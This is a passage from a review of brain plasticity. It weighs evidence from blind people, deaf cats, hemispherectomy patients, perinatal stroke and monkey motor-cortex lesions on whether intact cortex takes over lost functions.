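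Difficulty cannot fully explain the language findings, because sentences produced more activity than harder control tasks in the 2011 experiment. The response to difficulty does not rule out specialisation either. Xiao and colleagues point out that comparing hard tasks with easy ones can reveal sensitivity to effort but not what kind of information an area processes. Many earlier studies had the opposite weakness, because their language or arithmetic tasks were often harder than the comparison tasks. When one group gave the same blind people tasks involving word meaning, memory and self-control, the tasks activated partly separate regions of the visual cortex. Most likely, a broad response to effort coexists with some preference for particular kinds of content.

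Some responses to language may also be more closely related to vision than they seem. Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues (2025), in *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to turn singular nouns and verbs into plurals. The words were concrete, abstract or invented. If the visual cortex handles grammar, its activity should distinguish nouns from verbs in all three groups. A program given the blind participants' scans could tell nouns from verbs overall only in the motion area. There it succeeded with concrete words, with 55.9 per cent accuracy against 50 per cent for guessing, but failed with abstract and invented words. Concrete verbs usually name actions and concrete nouns usually name things, so the area may be responding to how much movement a word suggests.

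This would fit the input-independent account well, but the effect is small, and a direct statistical comparison did not show that the advantage for concrete words was specific to blind people. The program could also distinguish invented nouns from invented verbs in several other visual areas of the blind participants, which the researchers tentatively attribute to surprise. An explanation based on movement does not account for Amedi's results, which concern V1, or for the sensitivity to sentence structure.

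It remains unclear what V1 and its immediate neighbours represent during language. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that early visual areas responded to spoken words in people born blind, but their activity revealed little about which word a person had heard. The paper suggests that these areas may process whole sentences more than single words. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* reports that activity in and around V1 follows the rhythm of intelligible speech, and that this tissue is linked to areas sensitive to sound. Part of the response to sentences could therefore be a simpler response to their timing.

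The higher areas of the visual cortex, towards the front, have similar response preferences and similar connections to the rest of the brain in blind and sighted people, as the input-independent account predicts. The connections of V1 and other areas at the very back differ much more between the two groups, and the responses to language there have no accepted explanation in visual terms. Bedny's account is therefore most likely to hold in V1. To meet Makin and Krakauer's three conditions for reassignment, researchers would have to show that V1 performs a computation it never performs in sighted people and that blind people's understanding depends on the result.

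### People who lose their sight later

People who go blind as adults often show less change in V1 than people born blind, as we would expect if cortex is flexible only early in life. Sadato's group found that touch tasks activated the higher visual areas in blind people regardless of when they had lost their sight, but activated V1 only in those who had lost it before 16. When Cohen and colleagues repeated their Braille experiment in 1999, pulses over the back of the head increased errors in people blind from birth or early life, but not in people who had gone blind late.

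The visual cortex's response to language has a similar limit. *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) compared responses to sentences and to speech played backwards in people born blind and people who went blind later. The left visual cortex responded more to sentences only in people born blind. In both groups, parts of V1 became more active while participants prepared to answer, whether they had heard sentences or backwards speech. A response to doing a task may therefore develop at any age, while a stronger response to language seems to require blindness during a sensitive period in childhood, when experience changes the brain more than it does at other times.

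The limit is stricter in some areas than in others. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which an area of the higher visual cortex came to recognise voices in people who went blind late in life, and in which the way this cortex sorted sounds changed in broadly similar ways after early and late blindness. The effect of age does little to decide between the two accounts. Bedny's account predicts it, but it also appears in the motion area, a standard example of unchanged computation, where responses to moving sounds are clearer in people who went blind early.

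In *Rapid and reversible recruitment of early visual cortex for touch*, Merabet and colleagues (2008) report that they blindfolded sighted adults, whose visual cortex began to respond to touch within days. The response quickly disappeared once the blindfolds came off. The researchers attribute it to unmasking, as with the monkeys' fingers, and suggest that lasting deprivation could turn such temporary changes into new connections. The experiment supports unmasking but does not test whether new connections form.

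### How touch and speech reach the visual cortex

One proposed route is through connections between cortical areas. Everyone has these connections, but they become stronger without sight. The main evidence is functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together. It can indicate a link but does not prove that fibres join the two areas directly. According to *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas*, Broca's area in people born blind had more altered links than any other cortical area, including stronger links with five visual regions. Visual regions that respond to language in blind people are linked most closely to frontal language areas, and those that respond to arithmetic are linked to areas that process numbers.

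These links fit Bedny's account, but they don't explain how touch signals reach the visual cortex. Studies that Xiao and colleagues review found that the visual cortex of blind people is less closely linked than usual to the primary areas for touch and hearing. Links between V1 and the frontal cortex varied more among blind people than among sighted people, but remained stable in each person over about two years. These links were stronger in people with more years of education, so experience may help shape them.

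A second possible route runs directly from the thalamus to the visual cortex. The developing brain makes more connections than it needs and then prunes the less active ones. In a sighted infant, connections carrying signals from the eyes outcompete others in the visual cortex. Without those signals, stray connections carrying touch or sound might survive into adulthood.

*Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* (Paré, Lubell and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly touch signals reach V1. The researchers gave small electric pulses to the index fingers of 11 people who had lost their sight between the ages of 7 and 41, and of 11 sighted people, while recording the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In the blind group, V1 responded after about 35 milliseconds. The touch strip reached its first peak at 34 milliseconds, which leaves no time for it to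 pass the signal to V1 through several other areas. In the sighted group, V1 responded at 59 milliseconds. Paré and colleagues infer that blind people's V1 receives the signal directly from the thalamus. An earlier study had proposed such a path in people born blind, based on a similar delay.

The result is hard to reconcile with the pruning explanation, because someone who goes blind at 40 finished that stage of development long ago. The path would have to either exist in sighted people too, but be too weak to notice, or form in adulthood. The result also has to be consistent with Cohen's finding that disrupting V1 did not impair Braille reading after late blindness. Signals from the fingers may reach V1 quickly without the reader using them. Eleven people is a small group, and locating activity from recordings made outside the skull requires a model.

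Sadato had argued against a route through the thalamus because touching the right hand activates V1 on both sides. Each half of the thalamus represents the opposite side of the body and sends its signals to the cortex on its own side, so something else must carry the signal across. Both routes may operate, one after the other. Paré's blind participants had a second V1 response at 64 milliseconds, close to when the sighted group's first response appeared. Sound seemed to take the same path in both groups, from the thalamus to the auditory cortex and on to V1 within about 50 milliseconds, so at least that connection does not depend on blindness. Scans of fibre pathways in people born blind have found that the overall pattern of connections from the thalamus is largely preserved, with smaller local shifts.

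Reduced inhibition, or an adjustment that keeps the visual cortex's overall activity steady, could make either route more effective. Singh, Phillips and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Why Does the Cortex Reorganize After Sensory Loss?* that the cortex may reorganize to avoid the harmful effects of lost input. If so, cross-modal responses need not improve the other senses.

Blind people feel finer detail with their fingers on average, but this doesn't prove that extra cortex helps them. In one experiment, sighted people caught up after a few days of practice. In another, three people born without eyes had a sharper sense of touch than the average sighted person, but they were still within the normal range, and the finger maps in the cortex's touch strips looked ordinary. However, Sadato cites a larger comparison in which blind people's advantage did not depend on how well they read Braille.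 Practice at reading therefore can't be the whole reason, though blind people also get practice from using touch for much else.

### Rewired ferrets and deaf cats

Animal experiments can test causes in ways that studies of blind people cannot. Sharma and colleagues (2000) redirected nerve fibres in the ferrets whose auditory cortex came to respond to light, but did not touch the cortex itself. Its internal connections also came to resemble those of visual cortex. The pattern of incoming signals can therefore shape an area's structure as well as its responses, as Bedny's account requires.

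Von Melchner and colleagues (2000) showed that these ferrets needed the rewired cortex to detect a light. They also destroyed the part of the thalamus that normally relays vision, and the ferrets could still detect the light. Sharma's group suggested that the primary areas of all the senses perform similar operations on whatever reaches them. If so, the ferrets show one sensory area standing in for another of the same general type. Nobody knows whether frontal cortex, which has a different structure, would respond in the same way to signals from the eyes. V1 processing sentences would be as large a change as frontal cortex processing vision, so the ferrets lend it little support. The ferrets' nerve fibres were also rerouted by surgery, which blind children have not had.

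Deaf cats are a more natural example. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment by Lomber and colleagues (2010), who compared three cats born deaf with three hearing cats on many visual tasks. The deaf cats did better at only two, locating lights far out to the side and detecting motion. The researchers then cooled parts of the auditory cortex, which stops the cells from working until they warm up. Cooling an area that normally helps locate sounds removed the advantage in locating lights, and cooling a different auditory area removed the advantage in detecting motion. In both cases the deaf cats fell to the level of the hearing cats. Cooling did not affect the hearing cats' vision.

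Meredith and colleagues (2011) found a more drastic effect in three cats deafened soon after birth. These cats were no better than hearing cats at turning towards a light. But when the researchers cooled another sound-locating area on one side of the brain, the deaf cats almost completely stopped responding to lights on the opposite side. Hearing cats lost the ability to locate sounds there but kept their vision. The deaf cats had come to depend on tissue that hearing cats do not need for the same task. This meets the condition that behaviour must depend on the tissue. It does not clearly meet the condition of a new input, because some of the area's cells respond to light in hearing cats too, or that of a new computation, because the area still helped to locate things.

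Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, while cooling an ordinary visual area abolished the response to lights in deaf and hearing cats alike. Makin and Krakauer conclude that auditory cortex cannot substitute for early visual cortex. The experiment shows only that it did not do so in the deaf cats. Their visual cortex had been intact all their lives, so their auditory cortex never had to replace it.

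Land and colleagues (2016) asked whether an auditory area that has begun to serve vision can still serve hearing. They stimulated the auditory nerve electrically with cochlear implants and recorded from the area that Lomber's group had linked to better motion detection. The area responded to the implants about as well in adult cats born deaf as in hearing cats. More of its cells responded to light in the deaf cats than in the hearing cats, but far more responded to the implants than to light, so vision had not displaced hearing from the area.

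The auditory cortex can respond to an implant without the person being able to make sense of sound. Deaf children can learn to understand speech with implants, and they benefit substantially when they receive one before their first birthday. Children over seven can also gain a reasonable amount of hearing. If a late start limits what a child gains, recordings like Land's can't show whether this is because other signals have gained influence over the auditory cortex or because its circuits have gone too long without practice at processing sound.

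## Growing up with one hemisphere

In blind and deaf people the cortex is intact, but part of it lacks its usual input. Some children lose half of the cortex itself in a hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. Scans of blind people leave open whether the active cortex is responsible for an ability, but when a child without a left hemisphere talks, the remaining cortex must be responsible, because there is no other. It is harder to tell whether that cortex acquired a new function or already had some capacity for language.

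### Removing or disconnecting a hemisphere

Epileptic seizures are bursts of abnormal brain activity. If drugs fail to control them and they come from one badly damaged hemisphere, surgeons may remove or disconnect that hemisphere in an operation called a hemispherectomy. According to Practical Neurology's *Epilepsy Essentials*, the operation was first performed for epilepsy in 1938, on a 16-year-old who had seizures and left-sided paralysis from a head injury at three weeks old. Hemispherectomies now make up an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of epilepsy operations on children.

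The older form of the operation removes the hemisphere. Many surgeons now prefer to leave most of it in place and cut its connections, which is safer. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, describe two boys who had this done on the right side, at ages 2 and 14. The surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the hemispheres, and the fibres that link the cortex to the deeper parts of the brain and the spinal cord. They left the long fibre bundles within the hemisphere intact, and the tissue kept a reduced blood supply.

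Both boys could walk, run and draw when the researchers scanned them about three years later. The older one attended an ordinary high school and knew three languages. In the disconnected hemisphere, areas that normally work together still showed synchronized activity, but this activity contributed nothing to behaviour because the hemisphere could no longer receive signals from the senses or control muscles.

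Three kinds of disease account for most of these operations. Some children have had a stroke around birth, and in others the cortex of one hemisphere formed abnormally in the womb. The third is Rasmussen's encephalitis, in which inflammation gradually destroys one hemisphere, usually in a child who had been developing normally. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* (Ronne, Khoshnood and Santoro, 2026) gives its frequency as 2.4 people in 10 million. The cause of the disease is unknown, and surgery is still the standard treatment.

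### Walking, hand use and sight

Some abilities return much better than others. In interviews cited by the Brain Recovery Project, the parents of 115 children said that 83 per cent of the children could walk independently and 70 per cent spoke satisfactorily, but only 42 per cent of those over six read satisfactorily. In *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, Varadkar and Tisdall (2016) write that children walk again with an ankle splint but do not regain fine movements of the hand opposite the surgery.

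The difference is probably anatomical. Each hemisphere controls the opposite side of the body but also sends some fibres to its own side, mostly for muscles in and near the trunk. Walking can rely on those fibres and on circuits in the spinal cord, but moving one finger at a time depends almost entirely on fibres that cross over, which the surgery eliminates for one hand.

The limit on sight is even stricter. The visual cortex in each hemisphere receives signals only from the opposite half of the visual field, so after surgery the children cannot see anything to one side of where they are looking, with either eye. They compensate by turning their eyes or head. Even a very flexible visual cortex could not restore the missing half, because the remaining hemisphere receives no signals from it. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* mentions that someone born with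 only one hemisphere can develop maps of both halves of the visual field in it. Presumably fibres from the eyes can still take a different route before birth, but surgery is too late for that, even in infancy.

### Language after surgery on the left

Adults seldom recover language fully after extensive damage to the left hemisphere, but children often do much better. Varadkar and Tisdall summarise a study by Bulteau and colleagues of six children with Rasmussen's encephalitis. Surgeons in Paris disconnected the children's left hemispheres when they were between 4.1 and 8.4 years old. Four had already lost some language to the disease. All six regained speech, and their verbal comprehension scores returned to normal over the next 3 to 8.3 years.

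The children still had trouble judging whether sentences were grammatical, repeating words, producing statements, listing words of a given kind and working with the sounds inside words. Boatman and colleagues had seen a similar order of recovery in six earlier patients. Within a few months of surgery, those patients could tell speech sounds apart, and after a year they understood words and sentences but still had difficulty naming things.

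This pattern suggests that the recovered language draws on abilities the right hemisphere normally has. In healthy people, grammar and the sound structure of words depend heavily on the left hemisphere, while both hemispheres help process meaning. After losing the left hemisphere, the children best recovered the parts of language to which the right hemisphere normally contributes more. If the right hemisphere could take on any function equally well, we would not expect this bias.

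### The mirror-image account

Children with Rasmussen's encephalitis have had years of normal language and then months or years of seizures, and both make their outcomes harder to interpret. A stroke around birth happens before language begins and does not always cause epilepsy. Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) therefore considered it the better test in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*. They studied 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had lost much of the left hemisphere's language territory to such a stroke, and 12 of their healthy siblings.

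In the scanner, participants heard simple definitions, such as "an elephant is a big gray animal", and pressed a button if the definition was correct. The researchers compared brain activity during this task with activity while the same sentences were played backwards. All the siblings relied mainly on the left hemisphere. In the stroke group, 14 of the 15 relied mainly on the right, and the exception had one of the two smallest lesions. The active areas on the right mirrored (were homologous to) those the siblings used on the left. A follow-up paper, *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, adds that the layout of these areas resembles the usual one on the left.

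The location of the damage made surprisingly little difference. Even when participants had lost only the front or only the back of the left language territory, the whole network had developed on the right, rather than splitting between the hemispheres or moving into the nearest healthy tissue. Newport and colleagues conclude that only the left language areas and their counterparts on the right can support language, even in a newborn. This need not contradict Bedny's view that developing cortex can take on almost any function. Bedny expects an area to specialise according to its input, and the visual cortex of these participants had its normal input from the eyes. The result therefore suggests limits on how language can reorganise after a stroke, but it does not rule out a role for the visual cortex in people born blind.

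The stroke group did as well as their siblings on three of four language tests, including one with clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses. On the fourth, which was very easy, they scored 98 per cent and their siblings 99.7. The stroke group thought somewhat more slowly and had slightly poorer short-term memory, so the researchers had chosen tests that make few demands on either. The researchers had also excluded people with drug-resistant epilepsy or other serious complications. The results show what the right hemisphere can achieve in favourable conditions. As *Against cortical reorganisation* points out, most people who have a stroke around birth have some lifelong disability.

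Newport's group proposes that the right hemisphere can take over language in a newborn, but not in an adult, because a young child's right hemisphere already handles some language. When young children listen to sentences, both hemispheres respond, and the right-hand response fades as they grow up. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists*, compared 39 children aged 4 to 13 with 14 young adults and found a faint trace of the childhood pattern in the adults' right hemispheres. On this account, the right hemisphere of a child with an early stroke keeps a role in language that it would otherwise have lost. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* reports that among four-year-olds with left-sided strokes, those whose language pathways leaned further to the right had better language skills.

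The same explanation could apply to a woman described by Tuckute and colleagues in 2022, who grew up without a left temporal lobe, which is normally an essential part of the language network. She speaks English and Russian with no measurable impairment.

If the mirror-image account is right, these people are the clearest human example of intact tissue making up for a loss, but they are not an example of reassignment as Makin and Krakauer define it. Their behaviour certainly depends on the right hemisphere, but the areas involved receive speech in every brain and help every young child understand it. A defender of reassignment could answer that no typical right hemisphere handles complex grammar alone. Whether that counts as a new computation or more of an old one again depends on how specifically we describe the computation.

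The right hemisphere seems able to take over language only if the damage happens early. Heimgärtner, Gschaidmeier and colleagues (2024), in *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, tested 23 people with brain damage from around birth, nine who had had a stroke between the ages of two months and 16 years, and 33 without brain damage. Language leaned to the right in 8 of the 15 people with early damage on the left and a usable scan. Among those with a later stroke, it was on the left in every usable scan. Four people in the later group had lost language at first but recovered, and the three of them with usable scans still had language on the left.

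Both groups of patients still scored below the healthy group on language tests, by about the same amount. So earlier damage changed where language ended up but brought no visible advantage in language ability. With only nine people in the later group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

Heimgärtner's patients with early damage differed from Newport's, which may explain why their low scores seem to contradict Newport's results. Most of Heimgärtner's early group had bleeding or blocked veins deep in the brain, which usually spares the cortex. Only three were known to have had the kind of left-sided stroke that Newport studied. All three used the right hemisphere for language, as Newport would predict. The two who also had epilepsy had lower language scores than the third.

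### Spatial ability after surgery on the right

A recent case suggests that the hemispheres are not interchangeable even in infancy, because the left does not make up for a missing right hemisphere as well as the right does for a missing left. Smith and Young (2026), in *Growing up without a right hemisphere*, describe a boy who had his right hemisphere removed at six months. His seizures stopped, so his left hemisphere had years to develop undisturbed. At ages 6 and 10, he was still impaired on tests of visuospatial ability, which involves judging where things are and how shapes fit together. Smith and Young found no sign that the left hemisphere had taken over these functions.

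He is only one child, and his left hemisphere may also have had problems. But other patients show a similar imbalance. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) gives test scores for six high-functioning adults who had the operation as children. One of the two scales, perceptual organisation, covers tasks such as assembling patterns. The general population averages 100 on both.

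| Hemisphere lost | Cause | Age at surgery | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Right | Abnormal cortex from birth | 3 months | 91 | 72 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
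| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 years | 109 | 89 |

All six did better on the verbal tests, including the two who had lost the left hemisphere, so language seems to fare better than other abilities whichever hemisphere remains. The average gap was 24 points after surgery on the right and 13 after surgery on the left, but six people are too few to conclude much from that difference.

Other abilities associated with the right hemisphere fare better. *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals* reports largely intact social processing in people with one hemisphere, and concludes that social processing cannot depend on the right hemisphere in a rigidly innate way. How replaceable an area is may depend on how strongly its mirror-image area already shared the function.

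### Words, faces and tools

Word recognition normally relies more on the left hemisphere, and face recognition more on the right. In 2022 Michael Granovetter and colleagues published the largest test of whether one hemisphere can do both. They recruited 40 people, with a median age of 16.7, who had had a hemispherectomy in childhood. In the task, as described in Medical Xpress' *Adults who, as children, had half their brain removed* (2022), participants saw a face for three-quarters of a second, then another very briefly, and said whether the two were the same. They then did the same with four-letter words.

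People with only a right hemisphere and people with only a left hemisphere performed about equally on both tasks, although the researchers had expected the first group to do well with faces and poorly with words, and the second to do the reverse. The two groups averaged 86 per cent correct, against 96 per cent for people with both hemispheres. *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex* (Liu, Granovetter and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, gives the corresponding figures as 85 and 92 per cent, with 39 patients. Both papers suggest that one hemisphere can recognise both kinds of image well, though reliably less well than two.

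Comparing people who have one hemisphere with people who have two is not entirely fair, so a second experiment presented the images to the left or right of where participants were looking. In people with both hemispheres, an image on one side first reaches only the opposite hemisphere. The comparison group was more accurate with words on the right, which reach the left hemisphere first, but did equally well with faces on either side. The patients again performed alike whichever hemisphere they had, and they did worse overall than the comparison group.

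According to a Medical Xpress report on an early version of the paper, the patients matched the comparison group when words appeared on the left and when faces appeared on the right. In both conditions, the image first reached the healthy participants' less specialised hemisphere. The equal scores might mean that a patient's right hemisphere is no better with words than anyone else's. They may also reflect some extra ability in the patients, because a healthy right hemisphere can pass a word on to the left and a patient's cannot.

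Matching two short words is also much easier than reading, in which more than half of the children in the parents' survey had difficulties.

In *Differential functional reorganization of ventral and dorsal visual pathways following childhood hemispherectomy*, Ayzenberg, Granovetter and colleagues (2023) scanned eight people, four without a left hemisphere and four without a right, to see which responses appear in the remaining hemisphere. The participants looked at words, faces, tools and the overall form of objects. Words and faces mainly engage the ventral pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and is used for recognition. Tools and overall form mainly engage the dorsal pathway, which runs up towards the crown and is used to locate objects and act on them. In each pathway, one of the two categories normally engages the left hemisphere more, and the other the right.

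More patients showed the missing hemisphere's typical responses in the ventral pathway than in the dorsal one. Ayzenberg and colleagues suggest that the dorsal pathway loses its flexibility sooner because it matures earlier. Since they compared the two pathways in the same people, differences between patients in disease or age at surgery cannot explain the result. Despite the missing dorsal responses, the patients had little or no trouble using tools or perceiving shapes, as far as the researchers could observe.

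Liu's group also followed people who had lost smaller pieces of cortex. In three patients with damage on the left, including one who had lost the whole hemisphere, the area that responds to written words had appeared on the right. This is very unusual, since none of 54 right-handed students in an earlier study had word areas only on the right. In one of the three patients, a scan at age 13, before surgery, showed no word-responsive areas in the right hemisphere's language regions. A word area appeared in the right frontal lobe within eight months, and another in the right temporal lobe by age 15.

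This is direct evidence of change in adolescence, with a scan from before the loss for comparison. But the change was incomplete. Activity in these areas differed less between words and other images than it does in the usual areas on the left, and a separate scan still found a left frontal language area, which the surgeons had spared.

The remaining tissue can respond normally even when a person's ability is impaired. In *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2024) studied nine people who had lost the cortex for visual recognition on one side. The brain's response falls when the same face is repeated but stays high when the faces differ, so the size of the drop indicates how well an area tells individual faces apart. In the patients' intact hemisphere, the drop was normal for faces, objects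 and words, but the patients were less accurate than other people at recognising faces and objects. The simplest interpretation is that the intact side was doing its usual share of visual recognition and nothing had replaced the share once done by the lost tissue.

### Crowding

Functions normally spread over both hemispheres may compete for cortex when one hemisphere has to support them all, and neuropsychologists call the resulting loss of performance crowding. The idea came from children who recovered language after damage to the left hemisphere but had poor spatial ability, even though the right hemisphere, which usually handles space, was undamaged. Language seemed to have taken up part of the right hemisphere, leaving less cortex for other functions. Granovetter and colleagues suggest that crowding may explain why their patients fell short with both words and faces. In the adolescent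 whom Liu's group followed, words and faces did appear to compete for the same patch of cortex over time.

Sharing a hemisphere does not always do harm. Newport and colleagues also asked their participants to judge whether a speaker sounded happy, sad or angry, a task that mainly involves the right hemisphere in most people. The stroke group was correct 90.7 per cent of the time and their siblings 92.5 per cent, a difference well within chance. In the stroke group, sentences and emotional tone both activated the right frontal and temporal lobes, but in largely separate areas. To estimate how much overlap to expect, the researchers flipped the language areas in the siblings' scans from left to right. The overlap in the stroke group was smaller than this estimate. The two functions seem to have settled into different parts of the hemisphere during development.

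Crowding is hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that half a cortex has less capacity than a whole one. Both predict lower scores, but only crowding predicts a trade-off between language and spatial ability. If two people had identical damage to the left hemisphere, crowding predicts poorer spatial ability in the one whose language moved to the right. In Smith and Young's patient, language may have occupied the left hemisphere first, or that hemisphere may never have had much capacity for spatial tasks.

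### Connections within the remaining hemisphere

Researchers have also looked for signs of reorganisation in how the remaining areas communicate. Studies of functional connectivity at rest have found networks of areas whose activity rises and falls together, including networks for vision and attention. These networks normally span both hemispheres, so Kliemann and colleagues expected them to be rearranged in their six adults. They compared each remaining hemisphere with the same hemisphere in 1,482 healthy people.

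The networks were intact, and areas within each network were linked as strongly as usual. But the links between different networks were unusually strong. In four of the six patients, they were stronger on average than in at least 95 per cent of healthy people. Kliemann and colleagues suggest that this extra communication may be how the brain compensates for the missing half.

Two later findings weaken that suggestion. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* examined patients whose diseased hemisphere was still in place but disconnected, and found that links between networks were stronger in that hemisphere than in the working one. A hemisphere with no influence on behaviour cannot be compensating, so the stronger links may be a side effect of losing connections. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same increase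 in a middle-aged man six years after an operation that followed a massive stroke, so it does not require a young brain.

### Disease, age and surgery in adulthood

The hemisphere that surgeons remove in a hemispherectomy may have contributed little for years before the operation. Lynn Paul, one of Kliemann's co-authors, said in an interview quoted in Grens's *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks* that the other hemisphere has already taken on extra duties by then and continues with them afterwards. Varadkar and Tisdall note that repeated scans of children with Rasmussen's encephalitis may show language moving to the right hemisphere as the disease progresses. When they do, surgeons can operate with more confidence that speech will return.

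Seizures can disturb the healthy hemisphere too, so an operation that stops them may improve a child's abilities without any cortex changing its function. Conversely, poor results may reflect years of seizures more than the limits of plasticity.

Age at surgery is also misleading because it varies with the cause of the damage. Surgeons tend to operate earliest on children whose cortex formed abnormally, and in these children the other hemisphere is often abnormal too. Their average IQ after surgery is in the 30s, compared with the 70s for children with Rasmussen's encephalitis or a stroke, who are often older at surgery. In both groups, scores after surgery are close to those before it. Among Kliemann's six adults, the one who had surgery at three months had the lowest scores on both scales. A comparison that ignored the cause would wrongly suggest that early surgery is harmful. These averages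 also show how unusual the high-functioning adults in brain-imaging studies are.

Operations on adults help to separate the effects of age at surgery from those of age at injury. Cleveland Clinic's *Performing Hemispherectomy in Adulthood Doesn’t Compromise Seizure Freedom Rates* (2019) describes 47 people who had the operation at 16 or older, at an average age of 26. Language remained stable in all but one. However, 87 per cent of these patients had suffered the injury to the hemisphere before they were ten, most of them before they were two. Ahsan Moosa, who led the study, concludes that age at injury, not age at surgery, determines whether language moves to the other side. In most of these patients, the surgeons were probably removing a hemisphere that had stopped supporting language decades earlier or had never supported it.

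Patients' movement after surgery supports this explanation. Of the 33 patients who could walk unaided before surgery, 20 walked as well afterwards and 13 walked worse, according to NeurologyLive's *Hemispherectomy similarly safe and effective in adults and children with epilepsy*. Cleveland Clinic reports that the patients who moved best beforehand were the most likely to get worse. We would expect this if their damaged hemisphere was still controlling their limbs and the other one could not take over. The one patient who unexpectedly lost the ability to speak had a test result before surgery that wrongly showed language in the healthy hemisphere.

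## How movement and speech return after a stroke

In a child with Rasmussen's encephalitis, language may have months or years to shift to the healthy hemisphere. But when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, or an artery bursts, an adult may lose the use of a hand or the ability to speak within minutes. Many stroke patients later regain part of what they lost, and a common explanation is that cortex near the damage has taken over. Researchers can test this explanation most directly for hand movements, because they can make a small lesion in an animal's brain, map the cortex before and after it, and then disable the tissue that seems to have taken over.

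### From the first minutes to the plateau

Nerve cells stop working within seconds of losing their blood supply, but they don't all die at once. *Recovery after brain injury* (Nudo, 2013) describes experiments in which mice lost the tiny spines that receive signals from other cells within ten minutes of a severe loss of blood flow. The spines came back if the blood returned within an hour. In patients, tissue at the edge of a stroke often gets enough blood from neighbouring vessels to survive but not enough to work. If doctors reopen the artery in time, this tissue can start working again, and a paralysed arm may move within hours. Over the following days, swelling goes down and distant areas of the brain recover from the loss of their usual input.

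Gains that depend on change in the brain come fastest over the next weeks. In rats, signs of nerve fibre growth appear near the damage 3 to 14 days after a stroke, and signs of new connections appear there at 14 to 60 days. In most patients, basic control of the arm returns mainly in the first three months. Progress then slows, and many patients plateau by about six months, although practice can still help them make better use of the control they have.

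### Regaining a movement or finding another way

A patient who can't straighten an elbow may lean forward from the waist to reach a cup. Researchers call this compensation, and reserve "true recovery" for the return of the original movement. A test that records only whether the patient picks up the cup would count both as recovery.

Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*, filmed six macaques before and after destroying the hand area of the motor cortex on one side. The monkeys picked food pellets out of 50 narrow slots, each wide enough for only one finger. Half the slots were vertical and half were horizontal. The horizontal slots were harder because the monkey also had to bend its wrist. The researchers counted the pellets each monkey collected in 30 seconds and classified its grips.

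On the horizontal slots, three monkeys went back to their old mix of grips and regained between 77 and 91 per cent of their earlier score. The other three changed their grips and regained 11, 36 and 60 per cent. The vertical slots showed no such pattern, since five of the six monkeys changed their grips there and most still did well. A casual observer would have missed these differences, because within days of the operation an injured monkey moving around its enclosure was almost impossible to tell from a healthy one.

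### A hand map that grew and one that shrank

Researchers map the motor cortex by lowering a fine electrode into it at hundreds of places, passing a small current at each, and noting which part of the body moves. Motor maps have an advantage over touch maps because they show that a site can produce a movement, while touch maps show only that a site responds to touch.

In the 1990s Randolph Nudo and his colleagues used this method on adult squirrel monkeys that had learned to take pellets from small wells. The researchers blocked the blood supply to part of the hand area. Five days later, some of the monkeys began intensive practice with the affected hand, and after three to four weeks they were as skilful as before. The surviving part of the hand area had kept its size or grown. At some sites where the current used to move the elbow or shoulder, it now moved the fingers or wrist. Many researchers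 took this as proof that training makes neighbouring cortex take over control of the hand.

In a companion experiment, Nudo and Milliken (1996) gave the monkeys no training after the stroke. The surviving finger area shrank, and the elbow and shoulder areas grew. According to *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke*, the lesion had destroyed about 30 per cent of the finger area. After a month the area was less than half its original size, and after four months it was still a quarter smaller than before the stroke. Yet these monkeys also regained their earlier skill, in about two months. A third group, which started training a month after the stroke, recovered to a similar level even though its hand map shrank too.

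In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer conclude that a larger hand map is a sign of training, not the cause of recovery. They add that when healthy animals learn a skill, the map often grows and then shrinks while the skill remains. The argument is good, but it assumes that trained and untrained monkeys recovered in the same way. Nudo suggests that untrained animals may use their fingers less and their shoulders and elbows more, which would explain the shift in their maps. If so, a monkey could regain its old test score by compensating, and a larger hand map might still matter for the original movement.

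Motor maps also have a winner-takes-all problem, because researchers usually assign a site to the movement that needs the least current. Hoogewoud and colleagues report that two macaques seemed to have no hand area left after a lesion, but a stronger current at some sites still moved the hand. A site can therefore appear to switch from shoulder to hand when an existing weak connection becomes stronger.

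### Silencing the tissue that might have taken over

To test whether part of a map supports a recovered skill, an experimenter can disable that part and see whether the skill disappears. Liu and Rouiller (1999), in *Mechanisms of recovery of dexterity following unilateral lesion of the sensorimotor cortex*, did this with the two macaques mentioned above. They first injected a toxin into the motor cortex that controlled each monkey's preferred hand. The toxin destroyed the hand area and spread into much of the neighbouring touch area. For one to two months, the monkeys could not pick up pellets with that hand. It then improved over three to four months, but only to 30 per cent of its earlier score.

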